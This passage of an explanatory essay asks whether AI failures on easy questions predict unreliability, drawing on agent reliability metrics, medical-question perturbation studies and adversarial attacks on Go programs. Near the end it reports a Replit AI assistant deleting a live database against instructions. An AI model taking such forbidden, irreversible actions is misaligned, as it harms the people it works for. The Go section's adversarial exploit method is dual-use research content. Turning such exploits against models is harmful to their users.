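| Consistency | whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
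| Robustness | whether the agent copes with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it is right, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | how often it breaks rules and how much harm results |

To measure whether outcomes are consistent, they ran each task five times and computed (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. The measure therefore gives a high score to a model that fails the same tasks every time.

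The researchers tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline customers' requests, such as refunds and cancellations. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

Over the two years these models span, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

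Most models recovered well when the researchers made tools fail 20% of the time, which supports the point about retries. They had more trouble with reworded instructions, especially on GAIA. An agent can react to the error a broken tool returns, but nothing alerts it when it misreads its instructions.

Newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed overall. They were not much better at identifying which of their GAIA answers were wrong, and on τ-bench most models' confidence was almost useless for predicting whether they had succeeded at a given task. This limits a common safeguard, in which an agent hands a task to a person whenever its confidence is low.

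The small rise in overall reliability is partly due to how Rabanser and colleagues built the score. Agreement between repeated runs on the outcome makes up only a ninth of the score. An agent also loses points for reaching the right result by a different route, which often does no harm. Two of the three robustness measures had little room to improve because most models were already near the maximum. The separate finding that outcomes vary from run to run doesn't depend on these scoring choices.

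One objection to the approach is that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model that never fails would be reliable, but point out that current agents are far from that. Their study shows that high capability doesn't guarantee dependable work. However, it did not compare agents' reliability with their performance on trivially easy questions, so it is not evidence that failures on those questions reveal which models are undependable.

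### Medical questions with one detail changed

Two medical studies from 2025 come closer to testing whether a weakness on easy questions carries over to professional subjects. For Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the starting point was 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test. The researchers replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". In one question, for example, the correct option had been "Reassurance". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions, and six models answered both versions of these:

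| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

The article's text and table give different figures for three of the models. The rows above use the figures from the text, which match the drops for GPT-4o and Claude reported in PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*.

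Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning, since the medicine is the same in both versions. But the change also makes the questions harder. Someone unsure can often answer the original by picking the most plausible option, while the altered version requires enough confidence to reject every specific option. Doctors might also do worse on the altered version, but the study did not test any. It also did not include questions in which "None of the other answers" replaced a wrong option, which would have shown whether the models avoid that choice. The two reasoning models lost the least, so part of the weakness was already shrinking.

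The other study, by Shelly Soffer and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York, used altered puzzles much like the "unpuzzles" of Malek and colleagues. In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father have a car accident, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy—he's my son!" The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The researchers changed the text to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

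The researchers then made the same kind of change to a case from medical ethics. In the usual version, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. In the altered version, the parents have already agreed, yet many models still recommended overriding their refusal. This is good evidence that the same kind of error can affect both a riddle and a professional question. But Mount Sinai's account gives no failure rates, and the researchers chose cases where they expected the familiar version to mislead.

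No one appears to have published a repeat of either experiment on the models of late 2026. Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning* describes a different test, in which models, some of them newer, worked through cases step by step as a doctor would. Overall scores ranged from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis once they had all the data, but struggled at the start of a case, when there was little information.

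### Go programs that lose to a simple encirclement

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them completely. Programs have played it far better than people for years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that an opponent trained specifically to defeat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

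The opponent did not play Go well, but it got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the opponent's stones, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo misjudged how much danger the ring was in and lost it. Human experts have learned to use this strategy without a computer's help. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five other strong programs with the same weakness, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

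Beginners can easily learn how to defend against this attack, so it is a fair counterpart to an easy question. In Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, three attempts to teach the programs a defence all fell short:

- KataGo's developer added positions with such rings to its training. The improved program beat the original attacker, but a retrained attacker using a larger ring won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move. Another attacker beat the version from December 2023 in 91% of games, at a shallower search, with a trick that involved no ring at all.
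- The researchers trained a program and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The final program lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had already met. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program, beat it in 81% of games at a moderate search depth.
- They built a program on a transformer instead of the type of network that KataGo used, in case the network design was to blame. It was vulnerable to the same attack.

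Tseng and colleagues suspect that the flaw comes from how the programs learn. Each one trains mostly by playing against itself, so it rarely faces an opponent with a reason to build such a ring. For the same reason, the flaw hardly affected ordinary games and could not be detected from a program's average strength. Opponents that looked for the flaw won nearly every game by exploiting it.

There seems to be no published test of the attack on a KataGo version later than May 2024. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a July 2026 match against KataGo and then won two, according to 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다*, but the match is little evidence of whether KataGo still has the flaw. Shin started with a two-stone advantage and had five hours to think in the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI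 KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). That game was also mostly a quiet contest over territory.

The comparison with language models has limits because most of their work, such as summarising a report, involves no one trying to make them fail. But an agent that approves refunds or reads email from strangers will meet people who gain from its mistakes and can repeat any method that works. For such an agent, the failure rate on ordinary requests is a poor predictor of the losses it might cause.

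### Supervised and unsupervised work

One practical conclusion from these results is that nobody should leave a model unsupervised if it still makes absurd mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues make a version of this argument. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but it may be unacceptable when its output takes effect immediately. They cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An absurd error in a database command can be irreversible, even if the same error in a draft would waste only a few seconds of someone's time.

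The opposite conclusion is that failures on easy cases are weak evidence about real work, because models already do long and valuable work in spite of them. The 719-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to about twelve hours of skilled human work, and newer models have gone further. Whatever makes models miscount identical letters evidently doesn't prevent this. Refusing to use them for programming because of such a miscount would mean giving up real help for a poor reason.

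The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time. A model that succeeds half the time is very useful if someone can tell the good results from the bad ones, for example by running tests on a program, but it is nowhere near reliable enough for work that nobody checks. The strength of the case for supervision depends on how much harm an error would do and how easily someone would notice it, and an easy question can't measure either of these.

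An evaluator can also misjudge a model in either direction. Someone who saw only o3-mini's 96% on the original medical questions would have overrated it, because it missed a fifth of them after a single answer option changed. Someone who saw GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lose count after 43 letters might have expected it to fail at long tasks, and would have underrated it. The failures on easy cases in these studies are more informative about particular kinds of work than about a model's overall usefulness. A model that answers the old riddle instead of the altered one should be checked more carefully when an unusual case closely resembles a common one, such as when parents who would normally refuse a transfusion have agreed to it.
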